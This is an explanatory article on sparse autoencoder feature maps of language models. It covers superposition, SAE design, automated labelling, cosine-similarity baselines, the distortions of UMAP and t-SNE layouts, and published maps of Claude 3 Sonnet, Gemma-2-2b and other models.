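# Global maps of sparse autoencoder features in language models

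## What is a feature, and what does a map of features show?

A feature map is a two-dimensional chart of the units, called features, that a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary neural network, extracts from a language model's internal activity. Each dot stands for one feature, and readers take neighbouring dots to stand for related things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge and Alcatraz. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published well-known maps of this kind in 2023 and 2024. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

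### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. The vector at any one layer is that token's activation. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. This vector may contain hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

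Two kinds of layer write to this stream. Attention layers move information from one token to another. MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) work on one token at a time. They expand its vector into a larger set of units called neurons, apply a simple nonlinear function to each, and project the result back down. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which attention brings "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together at one token and an MLP layer then combines them into a representation of the bridge.

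Rotating the entire residual stream, along with every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So the fifth number in a residual-stream activation has no meaning by itself. Rotation preserves the angles between vectors, and feature maps rely on those angles.

Many neurons in an MLP layer respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one in a small model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. This makes neurons harder to interpret than one might expect, given that the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately.

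The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced this effect by training tiny networks to compress five artificial input variables, standing in for concepts, into two dimensions. When the variables were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each variable was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the variables in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

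Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a cosine of about 0.31, so when one concept is at full strength, its neighbours also appear weakly present. This interference does little harm as long as the concepts rarely occur together. High-dimensional spaces can fit many more concepts with less interference than the pentagon suggests. A space of n dimensions has at most n directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

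It is uncertain how far this carries over to a real language model, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) also cites recent work in which some interpretable concepts have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. A map that gives every unit one dot can only show such a concept as several dots.

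### The sparse autoencoder

If a model stores concepts as directions, and only a few concepts are present at any one token, then it should be possible to recover the directions from a large enough pile of activations. A sparse autoencoder is a cheap way to attempt it. Write x for an activation with d numbers. An encoder turns x into m numbers, where m is usually much larger than d:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + a)

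E is a matrix of learned weights, a and b are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each of the m entries of f is the strength of one feature on that token. (The literature also uses "feature" for whatever the model itself represents. The unit of the autoencoder is an estimate of that, and it is the unit that appears on a map.) A decoder then rebuilds the activation:

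x̂ = b + f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₘwₘ

The vector wᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i. When the feature is active, it adds wᵢ to the rebuilt activation, in proportion to its strength. The decoder has no thresholds or other nonlinear steps, so every rebuilt activation is a plain weighted sum of directions. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise the following loss, averaged over a great many activations:

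L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, here an L1 penalty: the sum of the strengths multiplied by a coefficient λ. With a higher λ, fewer features fire on each token and the reconstruction gets worse. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders of this design on 8 billion activations from the 512-neuron MLP layer of a one-layer model.

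An autoencoder could bring the penalty close to zero without changing the reconstruction by making the strengths tiny and the decoder directions long. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing every decoder direction at length 1. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of the residual stream of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) instead multiplied each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction. With either method, only the orientation of wᵢ matters for a map.

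The L1 penalty has a side effect as well. Suppose an activation is exactly c times a single decoder direction of length 1. The strength that minimises (c − f)² + λf is c − λ/2, so the autoencoder reports every concept as a little weaker than it is. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this at OpenAI with a different encoder, TopK:

f = TopK(E(x − b))

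TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then just the reconstruction error, and the researcher chooses the number of active features directly instead of searching for the λ that produces it. In a comparison of autoencoders with 32,768 features, TopK gave a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity than ReLU. However, it is less flexible because every token gets the same number of active features, even if some tokens need more than others.

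The dictionary is the full set of decoder directions, and m is its size. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on their small model. Templeton and colleagues trained three, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. The nominal size can overstate the number of live features, because many features die in training, meaning that they stop firing on anything. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it did not fire over 10 million tokens. By that test, 2% of the smallest dictionary was dead, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, which leaves about 12 million live features in the largest. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% of features dead without countermeasures, but only 7% in a dictionary of 16 million after they changed the initialisation and added an auxiliary loss that gets dead features firing again.

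A dead feature still appears on a map, because it has a decoder direction and plotting software will give it a dot like any other. The cut-off for calling a feature dead is somewhat arbitrary, because a feature for something that appears once in 50 million tokens would probably count as dead under the 10-million-token rule. Barez and colleagues list dead features among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders, along with duplicated features, splitting, absorption (a general feature fails to activate where a more specific one has replaced it) and instability between training runs with different seeds.

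The autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations is incomplete. Templeton and colleagues report that theirs explained at least 65% of the variance, so a map of its features may miss up to 35%. The maps discussed here use each feature's decoder direction, but a feature also has an encoder direction, its row in the encoder matrix E, which need not be similar. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who replicated the 2023 work on another one-layer model, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between the two. Bricken and colleagues found that features with very similar decoder directions, such as three that fire on different kinds of base64 text (a way of writing data as letters and digits), have encoder directions that are further apart, which helps the autoencoder distinguish them. A map of encoder directions would therefore probably show looser groups.

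### Where the labels come from

Training doesn't name features, so researchers name a feature by running a large body of text through the model, collecting the passages on which the feature fires most strongly, and looking for what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues illustrate each of their features with examples from its top 20 texts. For one feature, these passages all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, which makes the label clear.

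Nobody can read millions of such lists, so a language model writes most labels. Bricken and colleagues had Claude read examples of a feature firing, write an explanation, and then predict from that explanation alone how strongly the feature would fire on text it had not yet seen. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, and features scored much higher than neurons. One of the authors also rated a sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which, on a scale that ran to 14. The median rating was 12 for features and 0 for neurons.

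These results make it hard to dismiss the labels as wishful reading, but the labels describe a feature's strong activations much better than its weak ones. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script, which makes up just 0.13% of the tokens in their data. Arabic script accounts for 98% of the tokens where the feature is strongly active, but only 25% of those where it is barely active. The feature is also inactive on some Arabic text, such as several occurrences of the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature is active instead. "Arabic script" is therefore a fair but imperfect label, even though this is one of the features they picked because it was easy to check.

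Labels also tend to be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "fires on the word stop" gets a high score because it covers every case where the feature fires, and the scoring hardly penalises it for also covering cases where the feature does not. They expect the problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific. On a map, broad labels make neighbouring features look more alike than they are, so a group of dots all labelled "stop" may contain several quite different features.

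A dot's label comes from the text on which its feature fires, while its position comes from the decoder weights. Agreement between labels and positions is therefore a finding, since the way the map is made does not guarantee it.

### How close is close?

The standard measure of closeness between two features is the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. For vectors of length 1, this is the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates. It equals 1 when the directions coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. A value of 0.4, which corresponds to an angle of 66 degrees, is very high in a high-dimensional space, though it would seem low for a correlation coefficient.

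A short derivation, along the lines of *Accumulated Random Distances in High Dimensions* (2020), gives the reason. If each of a vector's d coordinates is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the vector's length is close to √d, and its dot product with any fixed vector of length 1 is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Dividing the dot product by the length gives the cosine between the two vectors, which is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d.

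The cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.044 for the 512 neurons of the 2023 model and 0.021 for the 2,304-dimensional residual stream of Gemma-2-2b, Google's small open model. A cosine of 0.4 is nine standard deviations from zero in the first case and nineteen in the second, so it is practically impossible for a single random pair.

But a feature's nearest neighbour is the closest of many candidates, so it should be compared with the closest of many random directions. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, worked out how the extreme angles among many random directions behave. In a dictionary of 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, the normal approximation puts the typical nearest neighbour at a cosine of about 0.16. This is nearly four times the standard deviation for a single random pair, but still well below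 0.4.

The weaker point is the assumption that random directions spread evenly over all d dimensions. There is no reason to expect this of directions that an autoencoder learns from real activations. If they lay mostly within 100 of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the chance standard deviation would be about 0.1, and the nearest of 16,000 unrelated neighbours would typically have a cosine near 0.38. The 1/√d baseline is the right place to start, but a cosine of 0.4, which easily exceeds it, shows only that the directions do not spread evenly. Testing whether meaning explains the closeness requires a stricter null model.

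### The map and the claims

A feature map has one dot per feature. A layout algorithm, most often UMAP, positions the dots by reducing the features' decoder directions from hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two. The text that pops up beside a dot, or the dot's colour, usually comes from the feature's label. Some maps combine several dictionaries of different sizes, so readers can see where the features of a small dictionary fall among those of a larger one.

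Researchers have made three claims on the strength of such maps and the measurements behind them:

1. Nearby features are related. Templeton and colleagues put it that "distance in decoder space maps roughly onto relatedness in concept space". This is a claim about directions in the full space, so one can check it without drawing anything, and a picture that seems to support it may have distorted the distances.
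2. Features split as dictionaries grow. In Claude 3 Sonnet a single San Francisco feature in the 1-million dictionary gives way to two in the 4-million dictionary and eleven in the 34-million one. The pattern by itself does not settle whether the model had eleven such concepts all along or whether the sparsity penalty carved them out.
3. The space has structure on a larger scale than these small groups. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, report that in Gemma-2-2b the features for mathematics and code form a "lobe" of their own, and that the cloud of decoder directions as a whole is far from evenly round. Early work on superposition had suggested that a network would spread its directions as far apart as possible. A lobe needs more than a departure from that picture to count as evidence of organisation by meaning, since any uneven cloud will fall into large regions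 once an algorithm has instructions to divide it into two or three.

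## How is a map drawn, and what does the drawing lose?

Most feature maps come from UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), an algorithm that McInnes, Healy and Melville introduced in *UMAP* (2018). It first links every feature to its nearest neighbours in the full space and gives each link a weight, then looks for an arrangement of dots on the page that puts linked features close together. Only the first stage uses the decoder directions, so the map cannot show anything the links leave out.

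UMAP works with any measure of distance. A natural choice for decoder directions is cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. It is 0 for the same direction, 1 for a right angle and 2 for opposite directions. McInnes and colleagues used it on a dataset that resembles a large dictionary, 3 million vectors of 300 numbers each for words and phrases from Google News. The layout took about 200 minutes.

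### Linking the features

For each feature, UMAP finds the k features nearest to it. The user chooses k, under the name n_neighbors. Write ρ for the distance to the closest of these neighbours. The link to a neighbour at distance d then has the weight

w = exp(−(d − ρ)/σ)

UMAP chooses the scale σ separately for each feature so that the feature's k weights add up to log₂ k. The closest neighbour always has weight 1, because d − ρ is 0. The other weights fall off with distance, faster when σ is smaller.

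Take k = 3 and a feature whose neighbours lie at cosine distances of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. Here ρ is 0.3, and σ has to satisfy

1 + exp(−0.2/σ) + exp(−0.3/σ) = log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585

The solution is σ ≈ 0.20, with weights of about 1, 0.36 and 0.22. An isolated feature might have neighbours at distances 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1, which correspond to cosine similarities of 0.2, 0 and −0.1. Its ρ is 0.8, so the differences d − ρ are again 0, 0.2 and 0.3, and σ and the weights are the same. In the network, this feature is therefore connected to its neighbours as strongly as the one in a tight cluster.

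McInnes and colleagues designed UMAP to even out differences in density. Their derivation assumes that the points are spread evenly over a curved surface, the "manifold" in UMAP's name. Real data rarely are, so UMAP in effect measures distances from each point on a separate scale, with a longer unit where points are sparse. Subtracting ρ, the distance from a point to its nearest neighbor, also gives every point a full-strength link to at least one other.

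The links so far run one way. An isolated feature may have as its closest neighbour a feature with many closer companions, which does not list it in return. UMAP merges the two weights a and b into a single one:

a + b − ab

This is the probability that at least one of two independent links exists, if a and b are their separate probabilities. Weights of 0.36 and 0.22 combine to 0.50. Weights of 1 and 0 combine to 1, so the isolated feature keeps its full-strength link and will probably land beside a group it barely belongs to.

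The cancellation also works for a whole dictionary. If every cosine similarity in a copy were cut to a tenth, which is geometrically possible given enough spare dimensions, similarities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 would become 0.07, 0.05 and 0.04. The distances would become 0.93, 0.95 and 0.96, σ would shrink to 0.02, and every weight would stay the same. The copy would therefore have the same network and the same map as the original, even though its nearest neighbours would be no closer than random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2b.

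### Placing the dots

On the page, UMAP turns the distance r between two dots into a strength between 0 and 1:

v = 1/(1 + αr^(2β))

The constants α and β depend on a setting called min_dist. UMAP fits them so that v stays near 1 up to that distance and then falls off roughly exponentially. It then moves the dots to make the page strengths v match the network weights w, by lowering a cross-entropy loss, summed over all pairs of features:

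w log(w/v) + (1 − w) log((1 − w)/(1 − v))

With α and β set to 1 for simplicity, the loss for a pair with a link of weight 1 is −log v, which rises from 0.69 to 1.61 as the distance between the dots increases from 1 unit to 2. For a pair with no link, the loss is −log(1 − v), which is 0.69 at 1 unit, 0.01 at 10 and 0.002 at 20. The loss therefore keeps linked features together and unlinked ones from overlapping, but it hardly changes once unlinked features are well apart. The weight w is also 0 for every pair outside the neighbour lists, whether the cosine distance is 0.65 or 1.2. The few links between clusters are therefore the only part of the loss that determines which clusters should be near each other.

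UMAP first places the dots using a spectral layout, which takes its coordinates from the eigenvectors of a matrix describing the network, so strongly linked features start close together. It then lowers the loss in many small random steps. It picks links with a probability equal to their weight, pulls the two ends of each link together, and pushes one end away from a few features chosen at random. Because the steps are random, the result differs from run to run.

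A small n_neighbors preserves fine detail but tends to break the network into many disconnected pieces, while a large one brings out broad structure and averages the detail away. McInnes and colleagues call min_dist an "essentially aesthetic parameter" because it controls how tightly the dots may pack. To show the effect of both settings, they ran UMAP on random points from inside a cube, which have no real clusters. When n_neighbors was low, UMAP made chance unevenness in the sample look like structure. They compare this to people finding constellations among the stars, and note that the effect fades as the number of points grows.

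### PCA, t-SNE and PaCMAP

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a much simpler method that projects the points onto the two perpendicular directions along which they vary most. The axes therefore have a meaning, and the map-maker can report how much of the variance they capture. That share can be tiny when the space has thousands of dimensions. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) notes that PCA represents clusters inaccurately and that UMAP and t-SNE are better for finding them.

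t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) is an older relative of UMAP. It converts the distances from each point into probabilities that the other points are its neighbours, with a setting called perplexity in the role of n_neighbors, and then looks for a layout that yields similar probabilities. UMAP's clusters are denser, with more white space between them. Kobak and Linderman (2021), in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, point out that t-SNE produces very similar pictures if one multiplies its attractive forces by a constant. So some of the white space on a UMAP map reflects the algorithm's balance of forces and would be there for almost any data.

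*From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2023) groups PaCMAP (2021) with UMAP among the methods that work by sampling pairs of points. PaCMAP uses near neighbours, random pairs and pairs at middling distances. It pulls the middling pairs together early in the run so that the broad arrangement settles before the detail. This may improve the arrangement of clusters, but a flat map still cannot preserve all the distances between decoder directions. Most pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular and so nearly the same distance apart, while at most three points in a plane can all be the same distance from one another.

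### Size, density, gaps and outliers

UMAP scales distances separately around each feature, so its map does not show how tightly a cluster is packed in the full space. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă, 2026) demonstrated this with two round clusters of 500 artificial points each. Their standard deviations were 10 and 1, so the second was about a hundred times as dense. UMAP, with 50 neighbours and a min_dist of 0.5, drew them at similar sizes and densities, even though the data were already two-dimensional and needed no reduction. A big patch on a feature map may therefore be big only because it contains many features. A variant called densMAP, described in *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray, 2021), tries to preserve density as well.

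The gaps between clusters are just as hard to interpret. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves a result for t-SNE that is close to the cancellation in UMAP's weights. t-SNE computes its probabilities from terms of the form exp(−D/2σ²), where D is a squared distance, and divides each term by the sum of all of them. Adding a constant to every D multiplies every term by the same factor, which the division removes. If the constant is large enough, the points in a clustered dataset become almost equally far apart, but t-SNE still draws exactly the same well-separated clusters.

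They also tried this on real measurements of 2,638 blood cells, and built an impostor dataset that has much weaker clusters but an almost indistinguishable t-SNE plot. The impostor still keeps the rank order of the distances, so a layout can contain some information about which features are nearest to a given one but none about how near they are.

In another experiment, Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equidistant points and changed the squared distances by at most about 1%. Depending on the change, t-SNE drew strikingly different pictures. The researchers chose the changes to produce this effect, so the result doesn't show that ordinary noise usually produces convincing clusters. But the starting point is worryingly similar to that of a feature map, because squared distances between random directions in 2,304 dimensions have a standard deviation of about 2% of their mean. Small differences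 in angle, including ones unrelated to meaning, could therefore have a large effect on the picture.

A map may also make an isolated feature look like part of a cluster. Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE cannot draw one point far away from all the rest, whatever the data, and found in both artificial and real datasets that distant outliers often end up inside a cluster. UMAP links each point to its closest neighbour at full strength, which also tends to pull outliers towards other points. Bergam and colleagues also destroyed a clear two-cluster t-SNE plot by adding a single point at the mean of the data. In high dimensions, such a point is closer to most others than they are to each other, so it becomes a neighbour of nearly everything. A feature whose decoder direction is near the average of its dictionary could have a similar effect, though they did not test autoencoders.

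### The starting layout

*A Critical Analysis* found that people commonly interpret the distances between clusters in layouts that do not preserve them. Readers of a feature map may do the same when biology features appear next to medicine features and far from code features, but much of that arrangement comes from the dots' positions when the layout algorithm started.

Kobak and Linderman showed this first with 7,000 points on a slightly noisy circle. From a random start, t-SNE drew a knot and UMAP drew a tangled web with several tears. From an informative start (PCA for t-SNE, the spectral layout for UMAP), both drew a circle. They then tested Becht and colleagues' claim that UMAP preserves large-scale structure in cell data better than t-SNE. Becht and colleagues had started UMAP from a spectral layout and t-SNE from random positions. Kobak and Linderman ran both algorithms from random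 and informative starts on the same three datasets, with 320,000 to 820,000 cells each.

| Algorithm and start | Distances: Samusik | Distances: Wong | Distances: Han | Repeatability: Samusik | Repeatability: Wong | Repeatability: Han |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMAP, spectral | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| UMAP, random | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| t-SNE, PCA | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
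| t-SNE, random | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.06 |

The distance columns give the correlation between pairwise distances in the full space and on the page. The repeatability columns give the correlation between cells' positions in a layout of 200,000 cells and their positions in a layout of the whole dataset. Samusik, Wong and Han are the first authors of the studies that supplied the cells. The starting positions affected the results far more than the algorithm did. With a random start, UMAP scattered the T cells of one sample across separate places.

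A map can be repeatable without being accurate. When t-SNE started from PCA on the Han dataset, it put the cells in almost the same places each time (0.92), but distances on the map had a correlation of only 0.28 with the real ones. A feature map may therefore look the same on every run only because every run started from the same positions.

Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, answered the objection that an informative start imposes structure on the result. They argued that a random start is more artificial, because the arrangement of clusters then often depends strongly on the seed. This is a good reason to prefer the informative start, but running UMAP from several random starts is still a useful test. If two clusters of features are neighbours in every run, the links between them must be keeping them together. This tests only the drawing,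 because the decoder directions stay fixed, whereas retraining the autoencoder would change them.

### Are the layouts worth drawing at all?

The sharpest criticism of these methods came from biology, where UMAP plots of cells are common. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) used several datasets in which each cell is a vector of gene activity. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full space with its 30 nearest neighbours in the plot, using the Jaccard distance, which is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they share no members. The distance averaged more than 0.7, which corresponds to fewer than 14 shared neighbours out of 30. Much of the loss occurred before UMAP ran, in the customary step of reducing the data to about 50 dimensions with PCA.

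The plots preserved larger structure no better. When Chari and Pachter ranked the cell types by their distance from each other, the ranking in the plot had a correlation of 0.4 or less with the ranking in the full space, and for some types the order was reversed. They also picked out groups of three to eight cells that were all equally close together and other groups that were all equally far apart, but the two kinds of group looked alike on the UMAP plot.

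The number of neighbours used to draw the map also affected which populations looked distinct. In a comparison of mouse embryos grown inside and outside the uterus, some populations appeared to exist in only one condition with 5 neighbours but merged into the rest with 50, while others did the reverse. New points that had no structure also took on a pattern like that of the cells when they were placed using a layout fitted to cells. Placing the features of a large dictionary on an existing map of a small one would probably impose some of the small dictionary's pattern on them too.

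Chari and Pachter trained a neural network called Picasso to lay out cells in any shape they liked, including an elephant. The elephant preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as UMAP and t-SNE did, by two measures. They concluded that such layouts are counter-productive for exploring data.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced those numbers but objected to the measures. Both measures concern distances, which neither UMAP nor t-SNE tries to preserve, and a PCA plot scored best on them. Lause and colleagues therefore measured what share of a cell's 10 nearest neighbours in the full space were also among its 10 nearest on the page, and how often its neighbours on the page correctly predicted its type. UMAP and t-SNE kept between 15% and 40% of the true neighbours and predicted the right type more than 90% of the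 time. PCA and the elephant-shaped plot kept less than 5% and were right less than 62% of the time.

The two camps largely agree on how much is lost. Recovering 40% of the neighbours corresponds to a Jaccard distance of 0.75, in line with what Chari and Pachter reported. They disagree about whether the wrong neighbours matter. Lause and colleagues argue that these mostly come from nearby in the full space and belong to the same type, so the map still places points in the right neighbourhood.

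That defence is fairly strong for cell data. The cell types came from clustering, which might have favoured layouts that show clusters, so Lause and colleagues repeated the comparison on simulated cells whose true types they knew, and got the same result. They also found that cell types look far more separate in the layout than they are in the full space. They take this as a sign that high-dimensional distances are a poor guide and that a layout may do better not to preserve them, while Bergam and colleagues would call the added separation exaggeration. When the true types are known, one can check whether that separation falls in the right places. Features have only labels that a language model wrote, so the defence applies only partly to feature maps.

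de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, take a middle position. The review has 21 authors, among them McInnes, the first author of the UMAP paper, and Kobak. They compare layouts to microscopes and telescopes, good for noticing things nobody thought to look for, such as clusters of retracted papers on a map of abstracts. Whatever one notices then needs a separate test. They also observe that clustering draws less criticism although it arguably distorts more, since it typically forces each point into one group or another. Bergam and colleagues, meanwhile, cite a 2026 proof by Snoeck and others that any method of drawing data in a fixed small number of dimensions must misrepresent neighbourhoods for almost all datasets. A better algorithm could reduce the loss, but not abolish it.

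It is also a mistake to colour the dots by cluster and treat neat patches of colour as confirmation that the clusters are real. Chari and Pachter point out that common software gives the same nearest-neighbour network to the clustering algorithm and to UMAP. The colours and positions then agree because they come from the same links.

### A score for neighbour preservation

The share of true neighbours that Lause and colleagues measured has a name, kNN recall (kNN stands for k nearest neighbours), and a map-maker can compute it for any feature map. For each feature i, let N(i) be the k features with the highest cosine similarity to it in the full space, and M(i) the k features closest to it on the page. Then

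recall = average over all i of |N(i) ∩ M(i)| / k

where |N(i) ∩ M(i)| is the number of features in both sets. A perfect layout scores 1. Random positions score about k/(n − 1) for n features, which is 0.0006 for k = 10 in a dictionary of 16,384. A map that scored 0.15 would therefore do about 250 times better than chance while getting 8 or 9 of every 10 neighbours wrong. Both facts are useful to someone about to read meaning into a pair of adjacent dots.

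The score's main advantage for features is that it needs no labels, but it counts all errors equally. If a feature is among the 10 nearest on the page but ranks 11th in the full space, it lowers the score as much as one that ranks 9,000th. Two older measures, which Sankaran and colleagues credit to Venna and Kaski, take the size of each error into account. Trustworthiness falls when neighbours on the page are far apart in the full space, and continuity falls when neighbours in the full space are far apart on the page. A claim that adjacent dots stand for related features depends on trustworthiness, while a claim that a feature has no close relatives, because none appear near it, depends on continuity.

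An average can also hide bad regions. Sankaran and colleagues' software draws an ellipse at each dot to show how much, and in which direction, the layout has stretched the space there, as cartographers do for maps of the Earth. A simpler option for a feature map would be to colour each dot by its recall. Feature maps do contain local failures. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows two features for music albums in Gemma-2-2b that are nearest neighbours in the full space but are no longer close in the UMAP layout.

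### Three inputs, three maps

UMAP needs only a distance between each pair of features, and there are at least three kinds of distance to choose from. The same dictionary can give a different map with each, even with the same settings and seed.

Maps are usually drawn from the features' decoder directions. The distances depend only on these weights, so features for the same concept in English and Korean text could appear side by side on the map without ever being active in the same document.

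Co-occurrence measures how often two features are active in the same passage of text. One way to turn the counts into a distance is to divide the number of passages that contain both features by the number that contain at least one, and subtract the result from 1. If one feature fires in 100 passages, another in 50 and both in 30, the distance is 1 − 30/120 = 0.75. By this measure, the English and Korean features would be far apart, whereas features for opening and closing brackets would be close whatever the angle between their directions. The length of a passage matters, because two features that never fire on the same token may often fire in the same document. Rare features have unreliable counts, and dead features have no counts because they never fire.

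The third input is the feature labels. A text-embedding model turns each label into a vector, and labels with similar wording or meaning get similar vectors. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) lays out 36,864 features of the small open model SmolLM2 this way. Such a map is convenient for browsing, but it doesn't use the decoder directions, so it gives no evidence about how the language model arranges its concepts. Any faults in the labels also carry over to the map. For example, different features that share one overly broad label land on nearly the same spot.

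A picture can combine these sources by using one for the positions and another for the colours. Li and colleagues did this for their lobes, positioning features with t-SNE on their decoder directions and colouring them by co-occurrence.

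## What have the published maps shown?

The best-known feature maps come from two Anthropic studies, of a one-layer model and of Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers elsewhere have since mapped features of Gemma-2-2b, SmolLM2 and two classifiers for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts in Reddit posts. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features and their labels, also has an interactive map. The maps differ in which features they include and in what determines a dot's position.

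| Model | Source of the activations | Features on the map | Position of a dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, first map (2023) | MLP layer | 4,608, from dictionaries of 512 and 4,096 | Decoder direction |
| One-layer model, second map (2023) | MLP layer | 20,992, the same plus a dictionary of 16,384 | Decoder direction |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | Residual stream, middle layer | Neighbourhoods from dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million | Decoder direction |
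| Gemma-2-2b (2025) | Residual stream, 26 layers with a map for each | Matches to a list of concepts, out of about 65,000 per layer | Decoder direction |
| SmolLM2 (2026) | MLP, layer 27 | 36,864 | Label |
| Two ALBERT classifiers (2026) | Residual stream, final layer | 4,096 for each classifier | Decoder direction |

### The one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues made both maps of their small model with UMAP, using cosine distance and 15 neighbours per feature. Readers can explore the first map in a browser. The first map uses a min_dist of 0.05 and the second uses 0.01, so the second map's clusters would look denser even if the data were the same.

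Before drawing the second map, the researchers had noticed from the text that several features responded to base64 and several to Arabic script, and that larger dictionaries had more of these features. They then used the map to check whether the features in each group also had similar decoder directions. Both groups appeared as tight clusters, as did many other groups tied to specific contexts. Because the researchers had identified the base64 and Arabic groups before seeing the map, those two clusters are better evidence than clusters named only after someone has seen them.

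Chance does not plausibly explain the base64 group. Three of the dictionary's 4,096 features are for base64. If a feature's direction had nothing to do with the text it responds to, the nearest neighbour of one base64 feature would be another about once in 2,000 tries. It is harder to tell how typical the two groups are, because Bricken and colleagues do not report how many clusters made sense and how many did not.

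Bricken and colleagues also added clusters to the first map by running HDBSCAN on a 10-dimensional UMAP layout of the features. HDBSCAN looks for dense groups, here of at least three features, and leaves the remaining points unassigned. The list beside the map is ordered by another UMAP layout, in one dimension. The dots, the clusters and the list all depend on UMAP's links, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

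A map of all features also includes some that probably mean nothing. Bricken and colleagues found a distinct group of features in some of their dictionaries that fire on roughly one token in ten million. Almost none were interpretable, and the group seemed to be a product of the training process. More than half of the features in Neel Nanda's replication belonged to a similar group. These rare features had almost identical encoder directions but not decoder directions, so a map of decoder directions would probably scatter them among the meaningful features.

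### Three neighbourhoods in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues took their activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract features. They published an interactive UMAP map and a guided tour of three neighbourhoods. Each neighbourhood surrounds one chosen feature and contains features from all three dictionaries.

The first tour starts at the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Features for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, are close to it. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County, which is near the city, are further out. Features for tourist attractions on another continent, including the Médoc wine region in France and the Isle of Skye in Scotland, are further still. The tour also includes a group of earthquake features from the two larger dictionaries that have no counterpart in the smallest.

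The claim that distance between decoder directions roughly tracks relatedness is based on the neighbourhood of the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The order of the neighbours is sensible and would be very hard to get by chance from millions of features. But "related" covers two different things here. Solano County counts because it is close to the bridge, and the Isle of Skye because it is also an attraction. A reader who accepts either reason, and chooses between them after seeing the neighbour, will reject very few places. The neighbourhood is good evidence that the nearest features are about San Francisco, but much weaker evidence for a smooth scale of relatedness beyond that.

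The immunology neighbourhood has several distinct clusters. The cluster at the top concerns people with weakened immune systems and the diseases that cause this. Down one side, the features move to specific illnesses such as colds and flu, then immune responses, then the organs involved. Down the other side, they move from microscopic parts of the immune system, such as immunoglobulins, to techniques such as vaccination. A cluster at the bottom, well apart from the rest, concerns immunity in the legal or social sense.

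The width of that gap on the page means little, but it is interesting that legal immunity appears in this neighbourhood, since it isn't a branch of immunology. It may be there because the two subjects share a word or because both involve protection from something, and the map can't show which explanation is right.

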